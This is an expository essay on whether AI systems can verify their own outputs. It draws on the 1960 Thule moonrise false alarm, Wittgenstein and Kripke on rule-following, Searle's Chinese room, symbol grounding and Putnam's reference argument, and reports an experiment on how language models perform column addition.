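# Rule-Following and Truth: Can an AI System Establish That Its Own Outputs Are Correct?

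## Two ways an output can be correct

The output of a computer system can be correct in two senses. It can conform to the rule, program or training objective that governs the system (rule-conformity), or it can be true of the part of the world it concerns, or succeed there (external correctness). Engineers hope that systems with rule-conformity will also be externally correct, and often they are. Philosophers and computer scientists have long argued about the cases where they aren't, and about whether a system that works only on symbols could detect such a case by examining itself. The argument now matters in practice because people ask AI systems factual questions every day.

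### The false alarm at Thule

On 5 October 1960, the newest radar station in the US missile-warning network, at Thule in Greenland, warned its headquarters of Soviet missiles. The warning was false because the radar had picked up the rising moon.

Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a study of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System since declassified by the US Air Force, describes the sequence of events. Thule had reached initial operating status only days before. Its antennas, each 400 feet wide, sent two flat radar beams across the Arctic at 3.5 and 7 degrees above the horizon. The moon crossed the lower beam and, 20 minutes later, the upper one. At the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, the alarm went to level five, the highest at the time. The pulses had traveled some 240,000 miles to the moon and returned after 2.6 seconds, and according to Time's *Reaching for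 the Moon*, they looked on the screens exactly like echoes from much nearer missiles. A pulse radar calculates distance from the delay between a pulse and its echo, so an echo that arrives after later pulses have gone out can be mistaken for one from a nearby object.

It is unclear how frightened people were. Time describes bombers poised on their runways. McManus (1996), in *BMEWS*, the memoir of a former Thule technician, describes thousands of threat warnings and says the doors of Cheyenne Mountain were shut for hours. But Ray places the command center of those years in an ordinary windowless building at an air base, which casts doubt on the detail about the doors. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, puts the reported certainty of an attack at 99.9 percent and notes that the sources disagree about the panic. The official histories describe less alarm. Wainstein, Cremeans and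 colleagues, in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, agree with Ray that the system produced no predicted points of impact and that NORAD treated the alarm as false.

In *The Limits of Correctness*, a talk to a congress of physicians against nuclear war, the computer scientist and philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) instead attributed the escape to common sense, since international tension was low, the system was new, and the Soviet leader Khrushchev was in New York. The missing impact points were a mismatch between two outputs of the same system. Anyone who relied on them was therefore making an internal check, a test that uses only the system's own rules, stored data, states and other outputs. The officers knew of Khrushchev's whereabouts independently of the radar, so weighing that information was an external check, one whose result depends on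 the fact in question by a route that does not run through the system's own answer.

### Program, model and world

Smith used the episode to ask where the fault lay. He argued that designers first form a model of the problem and then write a program in the model's terms. A traffic light controller, for instance, relies on a model in which every vehicle contains enough metal to trip a detector under the road. Bicycles contain too little, so cyclists wait at the red light even though the program runs exactly as written. Careful design cannot eliminate all such gaps between the model and the world, because a model has to leave things out to be usable.

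Smith drew three boxes in a row, with the program on the left, the model in the middle and the world on the right. Logicians have a precise theory of how programs and descriptions correspond to a model, but Smith said that "we have no theory" of how the model relates to the world. Every model differs from the world in indefinitely many ways. On this analysis, the Thule software was correct in terms of its model, but the model was too simple in a way that mattered.

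Ray's history supports this with a detail that Smith did not use. The Air Force requirement of November 1957 called for a system that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena. So the planners had thought about harmless things in the sky, but they did not list the moon. According to McManus, engineers solved that problem with a device that shifted the receiver's frequency every second and a half whenever a moonrise was due, so that the late echoes no longer registered. False alarms then came from other sources the planners had not listed, first from vehicles driving near the reflectors and test equipment on the site, and later from satellites and their fragments. Each time, someone had to change the installation or how people used it.

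None of these discoveries came from comparing the program with its model more carefully. Smith held that even a formal proof of the program would probably have missed the moon, since such a proof shows only that the program agrees with a specification (a formal statement of what it must do) written in terms of the same model. A simulation has the same limitation, because programmers build the simulated world from the model too. Action does test the model against the world. An industrial robot reaching for a wheel on a conveyor belt will grip it only if its model of the wheel's position is right, and force sensors can detect whether it has.

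In a 1996 reply, *Limiting Program Verification*, Ladkin objects that some systems need no simplified model of the world, and that leaving details out need not distort what remains. A count of five oranges in a bowl omits their color and price but is exactly true, and a program that does pure mathematics works on mathematics itself. The objection narrows Smith's conclusion but does not exempt the missile-warning system at Thule, which Ladkin too lists among the cases where nobody can precisely establish that the system does what its users intend.

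### Symbols, rules and language models

The computers behind the Thule radar were a symbol system, which produces outputs by operating on symbols according to their form, regardless of what the symbols stand for. A program that sorts words alphabetically is a simple example. It puts "missile" before "moon" by comparing letters, and would do the same if neither word meant anything.

A language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, fits the definition as well, although nobody writes its rules out by hand. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe how developers make one. They start with a neural network, layers of simple numerical units joined by connections, each with an adjustable weight. They cut a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and have the network compute, for each position, the probability of every possible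 next token given the ones before it:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

An algorithm then compares the prediction with the token that came next and adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty called the loss. Suppose the text reads "The capital of Australia is Canberra", and the network gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.1. The usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, here about 2.3. Once training has raised the probability to 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. If the text had said "Sydney" instead, training would have raised the probability of "Sydney" in the same way. The facts about Australia affect training only through what people wrote, and people who write about its capital are mostly right.

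After many billions of such steps, the developers have a base model that is good at continuing text but poor at following instructions. They train it further on sample requests with suitable responses, and then on human rankings of its answers, which favor helpful, honest and harmless ones. Millière and Buckner warn against the "redescription fallacy", the inference that a system trained to predict tokens does nothing except predict tokens. A system's training objective does not fully describe what the system can do after training. For example, a network trained to predict text about chess may develop internal states that track the board, and only a study of the trained network could settle whether it has.

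In this subject, a rule is any standard that an output can be judged to meet or fail, such as a line of code, an instruction or a training objective. Calling a language model's output rule-conforming is not very informative unless we specify the rule, because the same output can meet one rule and break another. Barring a hardware fault, the computation that produces an output always conforms to the model's program, but the output may still score badly on the training objective or break an instruction from the developers to answer in French.

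Reference is the relation between a symbol and the thing it stands for, as "Canberra" stands for a city. A statement's truth conditions are how the world would have to be for it to be true. A reader can understand these conditions without knowing whether they hold. For example, someone who has never seen the shelf can understand "There are 28 tins on the shelf." *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) uses separate symbols for a model's outputs and for what statements are about, such as the relation between Canberra and Australia. Philosophers disagree about what makes a statement true, but the everyday notion is enough to state the argument.

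### Four combinations

A shop assistant keeps the stock record for that shelf by a fixed rule: subtract the day's sales from yesterday's count and write down the result. Yesterday there were 40 tins, and the till shows 12 sold.

| | Output true | Output false |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule followed** | The assistant writes 28, and 28 tins are on the shelf. | The assistant writes 28, but a thief has taken two tins and 26 are left. |
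| **Rule broken** | The assistant subtracts wrongly and writes 26. A thief has taken two tins, so 26 is right by luck. | The assistant subtracts wrongly and writes 26, but 28 tins are on the shelf. |

The assistant can redo the subtraction to check whether the record belongs in the upper or lower row, but someone has to look at the shelf to determine whether it belongs on the left or right. Thule belongs in the upper right, with the undetected thief.

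The table shows that rule-conformity is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth, but it can still be evidence of truth. In a shop with few thieves, a correctly kept record will nearly always match the shelf, so it is sensible for the manager to trust it. That trust depends on the manager knowing that theft is rare, however, and the subtraction provides no evidence of that.

### The argument and its three readings

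The general argument that no system of this kind can certify its own outputs runs as follows.

1. An internal check compares symbols with symbols: an output with the system's rules, its stored data, its internal states or its other outputs.
2. Whether an output is true depends on how things are in the part of the world it concerns.
3. Therefore no internal check establishes that an output is true.

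*Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026), a study of a model's internal activity, supports premise 1 as it applies to language models. It points out that the model cannot check a sentence by inspecting the world directly and has only its learned parameters, the current context and its internal state.

The argument needs an unstated assumption, that the system's internal state, including the output, is always compatible with the output being true and with its being false. The result of an internal check depends only on that state, while the truth of the output depends on the output and the world. If the same internal state can occur both in a world where the output is true and in one where it is false, the check gives the same result in both and cannot settle which world is the actual one. In the stock record example, the figures on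 paper are the same with or without the thief. An opponent of the argument can look for outputs whose truth does not vary with the state of the world, arithmetic being the obvious candidate. An opponent can also argue that the internal state depends so closely on the world, through training or sensors, that few false outputs remain possible. The conclusion also depends on what "establish" means. If it means "guarantee", a single possible world in which the output is false is enough for the conclusion. If it means "give good reason to believe", we would have to ask how likely such worlds are.

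People also use the argument to support three different claims, often without marking the change from one to another.

An output can be correct in the sense of being true or in the sense of following the rules. These are different properties, and following the rules, however closely, does not make an output true. This applies to people as well as machines. Smith insisted that people also reason from partial models, and that a person forced to decide on a nuclear launch in a few seconds should worry us for much the same reasons as a computer would.

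Another claim is that a language model's outputs have no meaning. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that they express no propositions, that is, no contents that could be true or false. Its first premise is that a speaker's intentions help determine what words mean on a given occasion, since the same words can express many things. Its second is that language models lack the attitudes this requires, including intentions. This claim is much stronger than the one about correctness, and the two are hard to combine. If an output has no truth conditions, it cannot be false either, and both columns of the table are empty. Calling a chatbot's answer false therefore assumes that the answer has a meaning, even if only a borrowed one.

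The remaining claim is that a system's outputs may be meaningful and mostly true, but the system cannot know or show this through its own checks. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge*, make this claim about methods in which a model samples several answers, estimates its confidence or judges another model's work. They write that such methods measure internal states, "not correspondence with truth". An error that training has consistently built in will appear in every sample. They propose putting the model's reasoning patterns into a form that people can inspect and endorse, which would make little sense if the outputs meant nothing.

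Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, shows how easy it is to confuse claims about the two kinds of correctness. Within a few paragraphs, Rehak writes that AI systems' statements can be false and often are, that the meaning of a language model's output cannot matter to the system, and that language models strictly speaking cannot "make mistakes". These claims nearly contradict each other unless we distinguish two standards. A model that reproduces the word patterns of its training text has made no mistake by the standard of matching those patterns, but the sentence it produces, as readers understand it, may be false.

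It is possible to accept one of these claims and reject another. A philosopher who thinks that a model's words inherit their reference from the people who wrote the training text will reject the claim about meaning but may still accept the one about knowledge. Someone else may reject the claim about knowledge, holding that a reliable enough system does know things, without thinking that truth is the same property as obedience to a program. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) similarly treats it as an open question whether the related properties of coherence, connection to the world and competence occur together in AI systems.

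Even the most modest claim, the one about correctness, assumes that there is a fact about what the rule requires in each new case. This seems obvious for the shop assistant's subtraction, but less so for a trained network, because nobody wrote the rule down and the finite set of examples that shaped the network fits any number of rules that differ on new cases.

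## What makes a continuation of a rule correct

A finite set of examples fits many rules. Ludwig Wittgenstein made this a philosophical problem in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He imagined a teacher who trains a pupil to write number series on orders such as "+1" and "+2" and tests him on numbers up to 1000. The pupil passes, but when told to continue the +2 series past 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil replies that he went on in the same way.

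Repeating the old examples does not help, because the pupil's understanding fits all of them. He understood the order as other people would understand "add 2 up to 1000, then 4 up to 2000, and so on." The teacher may say that she meant 1002 to come after 1000, but she probably did not think of that step when she gave the order, and she cannot have thought of all the infinitely many others. She may say instead that she meant him to skip one number each time, but the pupil can interpret that instruction in his own way too.

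Wittgenstein reserved the term "interpretation" for replacing one expression of a rule with another. If every rule needs an interpretation, then so does each interpretation, and the process never reaches the next number. This leads to the paradox that a rule cannot determine any course of action, because every course of action agrees with the rule on some interpretation. Every course of action also conflicts with the rule on some interpretation, so there is neither agreement nor conflict.

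Wittgenstein thought this paradox rested on a misunderstanding. People must be able to grasp a rule without interpreting it, and their grasp shows in what they do in actual cases. Walkers follow a signpost because they have learned to react to it and because there is a custom of using signposts. Following a rule is in this sense a practice, and someone who thinks he is following a rule may not be.

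In section 258, Wittgenstein imagines a case without the practice. A person decides to write "S" in a diary whenever a certain sensation occurs, and no ordinary word describes the sensation. When the diarist later has to decide whether S has come back, they can compare the new sensation only with a memory, and only their own impression can settle whether the two match. Wittgenstein concludes that "whatever is going to seem right to me is right", which means that the word "right" has no use here. Consulting a second memory would not help unless something could test that memory, just as a second copy of a newspaper does not confirm the first. Wittgenstein then changes the case so that a gauge shows the diarist's blood pressure rising whenever the sensation occurs. "S" now has a use as a sign of rising blood pressure, and the gauge can show that an entry was wrong.

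This argument applies to a standard that only one party could ever apply, including that of a system whose only test of an answer is whether it accepts the answer itself. The argument does not show that a language model's English is private, since the words have public uses and any reader can object to how the model uses them.

### Plus and quus

The American philosopher Saul Kripke recast the problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), as a challenge from a sceptic about addition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) reconstructs the argument. Suppose that a person has never added numbers as large as 57. The choice of 57 is arbitrary, but since everyone has done only finitely many sums, there is always some such number. The person now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. The sceptic suggests that the answer should have been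 5, because in the past the person used "plus" for a different function, quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum the person has ever done fits quus as well as plus. The person will protest that they meant to apply the same function as always. In the teaching notes *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, Sider quotes Kripke's reply: "who is to say what function this was?"

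Kripke's sceptic accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125. She also grants the person a perfect memory and access to every fact about their past behavior and states of mind. She claims that none of these facts makes it true that the person meant plus by "plus". On the usual reading, she denies that there is any fact about meaning to be known, whereas someone who doubts whether the sun will rise tomorrow accepts that there is a fact about the sunrise and asks how anyone could know it.

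The person cannot answer the sceptic by citing an explicit instruction, such as learning to add by counting out two heaps of marbles and then counting the combined heap. The sceptic can reinterpret "count" just as she reinterpreted "plus". Perhaps, she can say, "count" always meant counting in the normal way unless one of the heaps being combined had 57 or more items, in which case the answer is 5.

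Kripke set two conditions for a successful reply. It must identify something that distinguishes addition from every rival function, and it must show why the person should answer 125, not just predict that they will. Nearly all philosophers accept the first condition. They disagree about the second, particularly about whether meanings impose obligations at all.

### Dispositions and malfunctions

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances. A glass is disposed to break when struck, even if nobody ever strikes it. Perhaps a person means addition by "plus" because they are disposed to answer with the sum. This reply covers more than past behavior, since the person would have answered 125 if asked earlier for 68 + 57. It also applies to computers, because a language model's weights fix how probable each continuation is, even for prompts nobody has typed.

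Kripke's first objection is that dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that a person would die before taking them in, and nobody is disposed to answer with their sum. The sceptic can redefine quus to differ from plus only for those numbers, so that the person's dispositions fit both functions. Simon Blackburn replied that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, although no one could get it there intact. Similarly, the person's dispositions with small numbers might extend to large ones. Paul Boghossian answered that the glass would still be the same kind of object on Alpha Centauri, whereas a person who could add such long numbers might need a brain the size of the universe.

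People are also disposed to make mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19. If dispositions determine meaning, this person means a function for which 28 is the correct answer, and has made no mistake. Like the diarist, the person can never be wrong. A natural repair is to count only what people do in normal conditions, when they are sober, rested and attentive. Jared Warren proposed in 2020 that a person means addition if they stably answer with the sum in the great majority of such conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the person could still mean some variant of quus and be answering wrongly by that standard. To exclude every variant, the normal conditions would apparently have to include the person's meaning addition, which the theory was supposed to explain.

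The remaining objection is that a disposition determines what a person will say, while meaning addition is supposed to determine what the person should say, even when the person gets it wrong.

Kripke extended the argument to machines in a long footnote and in a 1984 lecture. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess 2016) explains the lecture from a transcript. Kripke was arguing against functionalism, the theory that mental states are like the states of a computer program, which many different physical devices can run. Burgess's example is a function called nultiplication, which gives the product of two numbers below some limit N, greater than the number of elementary particles in the visible universe, and gives 0 otherwise. A calculator that outputs correct products until it wears out has behaved exactly as both a multiplication program and a nultiplication program require.

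We cannot identify the rule a calculator follows by saying that it would multiply numbers of any size if it never malfunctioned. A device malfunctions when it fails to do what it is supposed to do, and what it is supposed to do is not a physical property. A burnt-out circuit may be a fault under one program and normal operation under another. If a device fell from the sky, nothing inside it would settle which program was the right one. Even a self-test that compares the calculator's result for 12 × 12 with a stored 144 would not settle it. If the two differed, the fault could lie in the multiplier or in the stored number, or the device could be running an odd program perfectly. People normally settle the question by asking what the manufacturer intended, but that is a fact about the manufacturer, and the sceptic can ask the same question about the manufacturer's intentions.

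In *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, Stabler (1987) disputed the argument about machines, replying that the usual definition of physical computation already avoids the objection without circular reasoning.

### Four replies to the sceptic

In his reply on Wittgenstein's behalf, Kripke gives up the search for a fact about the individual and asks when people are entitled to say that someone means addition. They say it of Jones when his answers agree with theirs often enough, especially in easy cases, and when his mistakes look like ordinary slips. Answering 5 to 68 + 57 would not look like an ordinary slip. Judging what others mean in this way is useful because, for example, a customer who wants five apples needs a grocer who counts the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* makes clear that Kripke presented both the sceptical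 argument and this solution without endorsing either.

A community includes other people who can object, which the diarist did not have. But judging whether Jones agrees with everyone else itself means applying a rule, so if there are no facts about what rules require, there are no facts about agreement either. A community has also done only finitely many sums, and its members may all tend to make the same mistakes.

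Some philosophers have used this reply to deny that language models follow rules. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that when a person talks with a language model, only the person enforces correctness and is responsible for the result, and that more capable models would not change this. Schlangen (2022), in *Norm Participation Grounds Language*, distinguishes conforming to a norm from participating in it. A captioning model that outputs "tiger" for pictures of tigers conforms to a norm, but a speaker can also give reasons for using the word and accept or dispute a correction. This contrast is less sharp for chatbots, because developers correct them during training and they respond to objections. Fenoglio's criterion still excludes them, because it concerns a position in a social practice, which no behavior could secure. The criterion bears more on who is responsible for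 an output than on whether the output is correct.

Ruth Millikan bases the standard of correctness on history. On her account, hearts are for pumping blood because earlier hearts helped their owners survive and reproduce by pumping it. A heart that stops is therefore malfunctioning, whatever it is disposed to do. If human capacities for using words and numbers have functions of this kind, what people do can differ from what they are supposed to do, which explains how mistakes are possible. Burgess, who does not discuss Millikan, rejects the premise that history can create functions. He holds that an artificial heart has a purpose because its inventor gave it one, but that natural selection involves no agent and therefore no purpose. Even if history does create functions, no ancestor gained anything from meaning plus instead of a quus function that differs from it only for numbers nobody ever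 encountered. The account also fits language models poorly, because training selects weights that predict text well. A model trained on text that often names Sydney as Australia's capital would be fulfilling its function when it repeated the error.

John McDowell and Boghossian deny that meaning has to consist in anything more basic. McDowell argues that the sceptic makes the mistake Wittgenstein diagnosed, of assuming that whatever is in a person's mind must be interpreted before it can apply to anything. Boghossian is sympathetic to the idea that the contents of thoughts are irreducible, though he finds it implausible for the meanings of words. Kripke considered such a view and called it desperate, because it leaves the state of meaning addition "completely mysterious". The failure of attempts to reduce meaning to something else counts in the view's favor. But the view provides no test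 for what is meant, so someone who accepted it could examine every weight in a network without learning whether the network meant plus.

David Lewis argued in 1983 that addition is more natural than quus, the sceptic's alternative. Someone who adds treats large numbers the same way as small ones, while someone who applies quus treats them differently. Lewis thought that the most natural of the meanings that fit a person's usage has the best claim to be the right one, and that naturalness is a feature of reality, not of human taste. This explains why the teacher's "same" seems better than the pupil's. Boghossian objects that he sees no obvious notion of naturalness that covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. Speakers also seem to know what they mean without first working out which candidate is most natural. Lewis's proposal works best as a tie-breaker, since people do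 sometimes follow rules that change at a threshold, as when they calculate income tax.

None of these replies has won general agreement, but the communal, historical and naturalness replies all place the standard at least partly outside the individual following the rule. If any of them is right, a further limitation of a purely internal check is that it leaves out that part of the standard. The shop assistant who redoes the subtraction learns that two attempts agree, but whether both count as subtraction depends partly on how other people subtract, on the history of the skill or on what subtraction itself is like.

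### Addition with a supplied rule

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, brought the problem to language models. They argue that success on a finite set of test questions, even unusual ones, does not show that a model has acquired the rule behind them. In one experiment they supplied the rule. The prompt described a way to add two numbers, A and B, column by column, keeping track of a carry C and an output string O. Each step adds the last digits of A and B to the carry, puts the resulting digit at the front of O and removes the last digits of A and B. For 95 + 17 the steps are:

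(95, 17, 0, "") → (9, 1, 1, "2") → (0, 0, 1, "12") → 112

The models had to write out every step and then the sum. The test had 100 problems at each of seven lengths, from 5 to 35 digits. The rule was the same throughout, and only the number of repetitions changed. The researchers scored the final sum and checked the written steps against the correct sequence.

Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, got 90% of the sums right at 5 digits and 39% at 35. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct fell from 82% to 0%. A person who makes occasional slips will also fail more often on longer sums, so these declines do not by themselves show that a model was following some other rule. If the risk of a slip is the same for every digit, a 90% chance of getting 5 digits right implies a chance of 0.9⁷, or about 48%, of getting 35 right. Qwen3-32B's 39% is not far below that. The same calculation gives about 25%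 for Llama, so its fall to zero is harder to explain as an accumulation of slips.

The written steps are stronger evidence. Only 24 of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct five-digit sums came with a correct execution of the rule. In one problem, 55900 + 40560, the model shortened A and B correctly but put a 0 at the front of the output at every step. Its last recorded state would have given 100000, but it gave the correct answer, 96460. Across all lengths, only 28 of the model's 594 correct sums matched the value its last step would return. It removed digits correctly in more than 99.9% of steps, but its carries were right only 49.4% of the time, about as often as if it had always written the same carry. An appendix reports that more lenient scoring still found no correct executions, which is hard to reconcile with the figure of 24, but on either count most of the correct sums did not come from the steps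 the model wrote down.

So a right answer does not show that the rule was followed. The model must have had another way of getting the sums, and Barman and colleagues cite earlier findings that language models do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics rather than a single general procedure. Such heuristics may be reliable for short numbers, so the correct answers need not be luck, but someone who saw only the answers couldn't tell how far that reliability extends. Yes-or-no answers show even less about how a model reached them. On 500 geometry problems with the criterion stated in the prompt, OLMo-2-0325-32B-Instruct answered 57.4% correctly but gave sound working for only 17.6%.

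These are small open models by the standards of late 2026, and the researchers switched off the Qwen3 models' extended reasoning mode. They acknowledge that tools, training on intermediate steps or better ways of representing positions may extend performance. They tested one such change on Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model, trained on numbers of up to 20 digits. It got none of the sums with 23 or 24 digits right with ordinary training, but 34% with a scheme that marked each digit's column. A model that can run a calculator program would presumably add 35-digit numbers correctly.

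Even a perfect score would not satisfy Kripke's sceptic, who can always propose a function that matches addition at every length tested but differs at the next. The failures do not support her either, because the researchers had to assume that addition was the correct standard to count them as failures.

### Rules that depend on the world

The shop assistant could follow the rule and still produce a false stock record because the rule mentioned only figures. Many rules refer to things in the world. In English, the word "cat" applies to cats, so whether someone who points and says "That is a cat" has applied the word correctly depends on the animal. Examining the speaker's words, memory or reasoning could not settle it. If the assistant's rule had been to write down the number of tins on the shelf, the record would have broken the rule as well as being false, because of the undetected theft.

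Whether "cat" is the correct word for something depends on what the thing is, not just on how it looks to the speaker. A speaker could follow a rule to say "cat" whenever something looks a certain way to them without knowing anything about the animal. But that rule would also allow calling a lifelike toy a cat, so it is not the rule for the English word.

Misunderstanding a word is still different from being mistaken about a thing. Schlangen describes a speaker who glimpses Tibby, an oversized tabby, and says "There is a tiger." The speaker understands the word, knows that a tiger would be a mammal, and picks the right sentence for the belief, but the belief is wrong because the speaker misperceived the cat. If the speaker looked closely at Tibby in good light and went on saying "tiger", though, listeners would start to doubt that the speaker knew what the word meant. Part of understanding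 a word like "tiger" is applying it correctly to actual animals in plain cases.

A computer can score a language model's output against the training objective without any information about Australia. But whether the output follows the English rule for "capital" depends on which city is Australia's capital. An output that names Sydney breaks the rule because the capital is Canberra.

The communal reply raises the question of whether agreement decides what is true. In section 241 of *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein has an imagined critic ask this. He answers that what people say is true or false, and that they agree in the language they use. He distinguishes describing a method of measurement from reporting a result. Everyone in the shop may agree about how to count tins and believe that there are 28, but if a thief has taken two, there are 26. Their agreement about how to count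 gives "28" its meaning, but it doesn't make the sentence on the stock record true.

The separation is not complete, because Wittgenstein holds that communication also requires agreement in judgments. If careful people with good tape measures kept getting different lengths for the same table, the word "measure" would lose its use. By the same reasoning, a community could hardly be wrong about most of the cats it sees at close range, since its word would then not mean "cat". Its members can still all be wrong about distant, hidden or complicated matters, such as a long sum in which everyone makes the same slip. If communal agreement settled those matters too, the whole community would be in the diarist's position, where whatever seems right is right.

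## What ties symbols to things

A shop worker who is unsure what "tin" means can ask a colleague to point at one. A language model trained only on text has never encountered a tin, and has learned the word only through its relations to other words. Grounding is whatever connects a system's symbols to the things they stand for. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such a model has any grounding. This affects the argument about checking, because an output without truth conditions cannot be false.

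### A room, a dictionary and an octopus

The best-known statement of the problem is a thought experiment from the philosopher John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He uses the rules, which identify characters only by shape, to choose which characters to hand back in response to the third batch. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions, and they take what he hands back as answers. He becomes so good at following the rules that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's.

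Searle was responding to claims about programs that Roger Schank's group at Yale had written to answer questions about stories. If a story described a man storming out of a restaurant after getting a burnt hamburger, such a program could answer that he did not eat it, although the story never says so. Searle would produce such answers in Chinese without knowing that they concerned hamburgers. A computer running the same program has nothing that Searle lacks, so he concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. The symbols in a program have "only a syntax but no semantics", meaning that the program has rules about their form but nothing that gives them meaning.

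Many critics replied that the man is only one part of a system that includes the rules and the stored text, and that the whole system might understand Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorize everything and work outdoors, and that he would then be the whole system and still understand no Chinese. But memorizing the rules may not make him the one who is answering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes an objection by the philosopher David Cole, who imagines someone asking the room in Chinese what it had for breakfast. The reply would not report Searle's breakfast or express his opinions. So if the program creates any understanding, it does not belong to Searle, and his ignorance of Chinese is poor evidence that there is none.

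Other critics proposed putting the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle replied that the camera's signals would reach him as more Chinese characters, and that he would move the robot's arm without knowing it had one. But his conclusion is about understanding, and a symbol can refer to something even if its producer understands nothing. For example, the word "tomatoes" on a tin refers to tomatoes, although the machine that printed the label does not understand the word.

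Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), asked how symbols get their meaning. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a second language from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese, so that each definition leads to more unknown characters. This would be difficult but perhaps not impossible, since scholars have deciphered ancient languages by drawing on their first language and their knowledge of the world. Harnad thought that a learner with no first language could never find out what anything meant, and that a purely symbolic system is in the same position. Its symbols, like the words in a book, get their meaning from the people who interpret them.

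Harnad thought the problem could be solved. A system could learn to recognize horses from sensor input by detecting the features that distinguish horses from anything it might confuse them with. "Horse" would then name that category. Once the system had also learned "stripes", it could learn "zebra" from a description, without having seen a zebra. Harnad suggested using neural networks to learn the categories. He did not count these networks as symbol systems in his strict sense, because their internal patterns do not combine according to a formal grammar. A language model trained only on text is a neural network without sensors, so by his standard it still lacks grounding.

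The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the worry to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), using a thought experiment. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict how one of them will reply to the other. It then cuts the cable and takes that person's place. It manages small talk, but when the other islander reports a bear attack and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it cannot help, because it has no idea what bears or sticks are. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on linguistic form has no way to learn meaning, which they defined as the relation between words and what speakers intend to communicate.

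Current language models give sensible advice about bears because people have written a lot about bears. So the octopus failed partly because it had read so little. This does not refute Bender and Koller, because they were arguing about what form could teach in principle, and the models' good advice may come from patterns in other people's advice. Many current models also train on images, which would satisfy part of Harnad's requirement but would not have persuaded Searle.

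### Relabelling the world

In a later version of his argument, *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990), Searle pointed out that the room's occupant could take the characters to stand for chess moves, and an onlooker could read them as predictions about the stock market. Formal rules do not favor any of these interpretations. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam had already proved in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) that even if we know the truth value of every sentence in a language, we cannot work out what its words refer to.

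Iseda (1997), in *Putnam's model theoretic argument*, illustrates the idea with three words and five objects, but three objects are enough. Suppose the world contains only a cat, a dog and a tree, and the dog chases the cat. We can reassign every word by a fixed scheme that puts the dog in place of the cat, the tree in place of the dog and the cat in place of the tree.

| Expression | Usual reference | Reference after relabelling |
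|---|---|---|
| "Tibby" | the cat | the dog |
| "Rex" | the dog | the tree |
| "Old Oak" | the tree | the cat |
| "purrs" | the cat | the dog |
| "has legs" | the cat and the dog | the dog and the tree |
| "chases" | the dog to the cat | the tree to the dog |

"Tibby purrs" was true because "Tibby" named the cat and "purrs" applied to the cat. It is still true because "Tibby" now names the dog and "purrs" now applies to the dog. "Old Oak has legs" was false and is still false, since "Old Oak" now names the cat and "has legs" no longer applies to the cat. "Rex chases Tibby" also remains true. Nothing in the world has changed, but "Rex" now names the tree, and "chases" now stands for a different relation that holds only between the tree and the dog.

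The general reason is simple. Let π be the relabelling, which sends each object to exactly one object and never sends two objects to the same one. Then for any object *a* and any set of objects *P*:

*a* is in *P* if and only if π(*a*) is in π(*P*)

Every simple sentence therefore keeps its truth value, and so does every sentence built from simple ones with "not", "and" or "everything". Three objects can be arranged in six ways, which leaves five rivals to the usual scheme, and with ten objects there are more than three million rivals.

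Putnam showed how to construct rival schemes that do not fail when circumstances change. Suppose that "cat" stands for cherries and "mat" for trees in any possible world where a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree. In worlds where a cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, the words have their usual reference. In all other worlds, they stand for two kinds of things that are never on each other. "A cat is on a mat" is then true in exactly the same worlds as before, though in many of them it is about cherries. So even the truth conditions of whole sentences do not determine what the individual words refer to.

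Like Kripke's quus, the rival schemes fit everything the speaker has said. They also fit everything a language model could output and every result of an internal check. No true output becomes false, because the relabelling preserves truth. But in *Realism and Reason* (1977), Putnam drew a further conclusion that threatens the distinction between following rules and being right. He considered an ideal theory, one that is consistent and agrees with every observation anyone will ever make. If the world contains enough objects, they can be assigned to the theory's words in a way that makes the theory true. If nothing except the theory determines what its words refer to, we cannot say that this assignment is wrong, so the theory cannot be false.

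An output can be mistaken only if something other than its own truth helps to determine what its words refer to. The stock record lists 28 tins on the shelf, but a thief has left only 26. If "tins" referred to whatever made the record true, it could refer to the 26 tins and two other objects on the shelf, and the theft would never make the record wrong.

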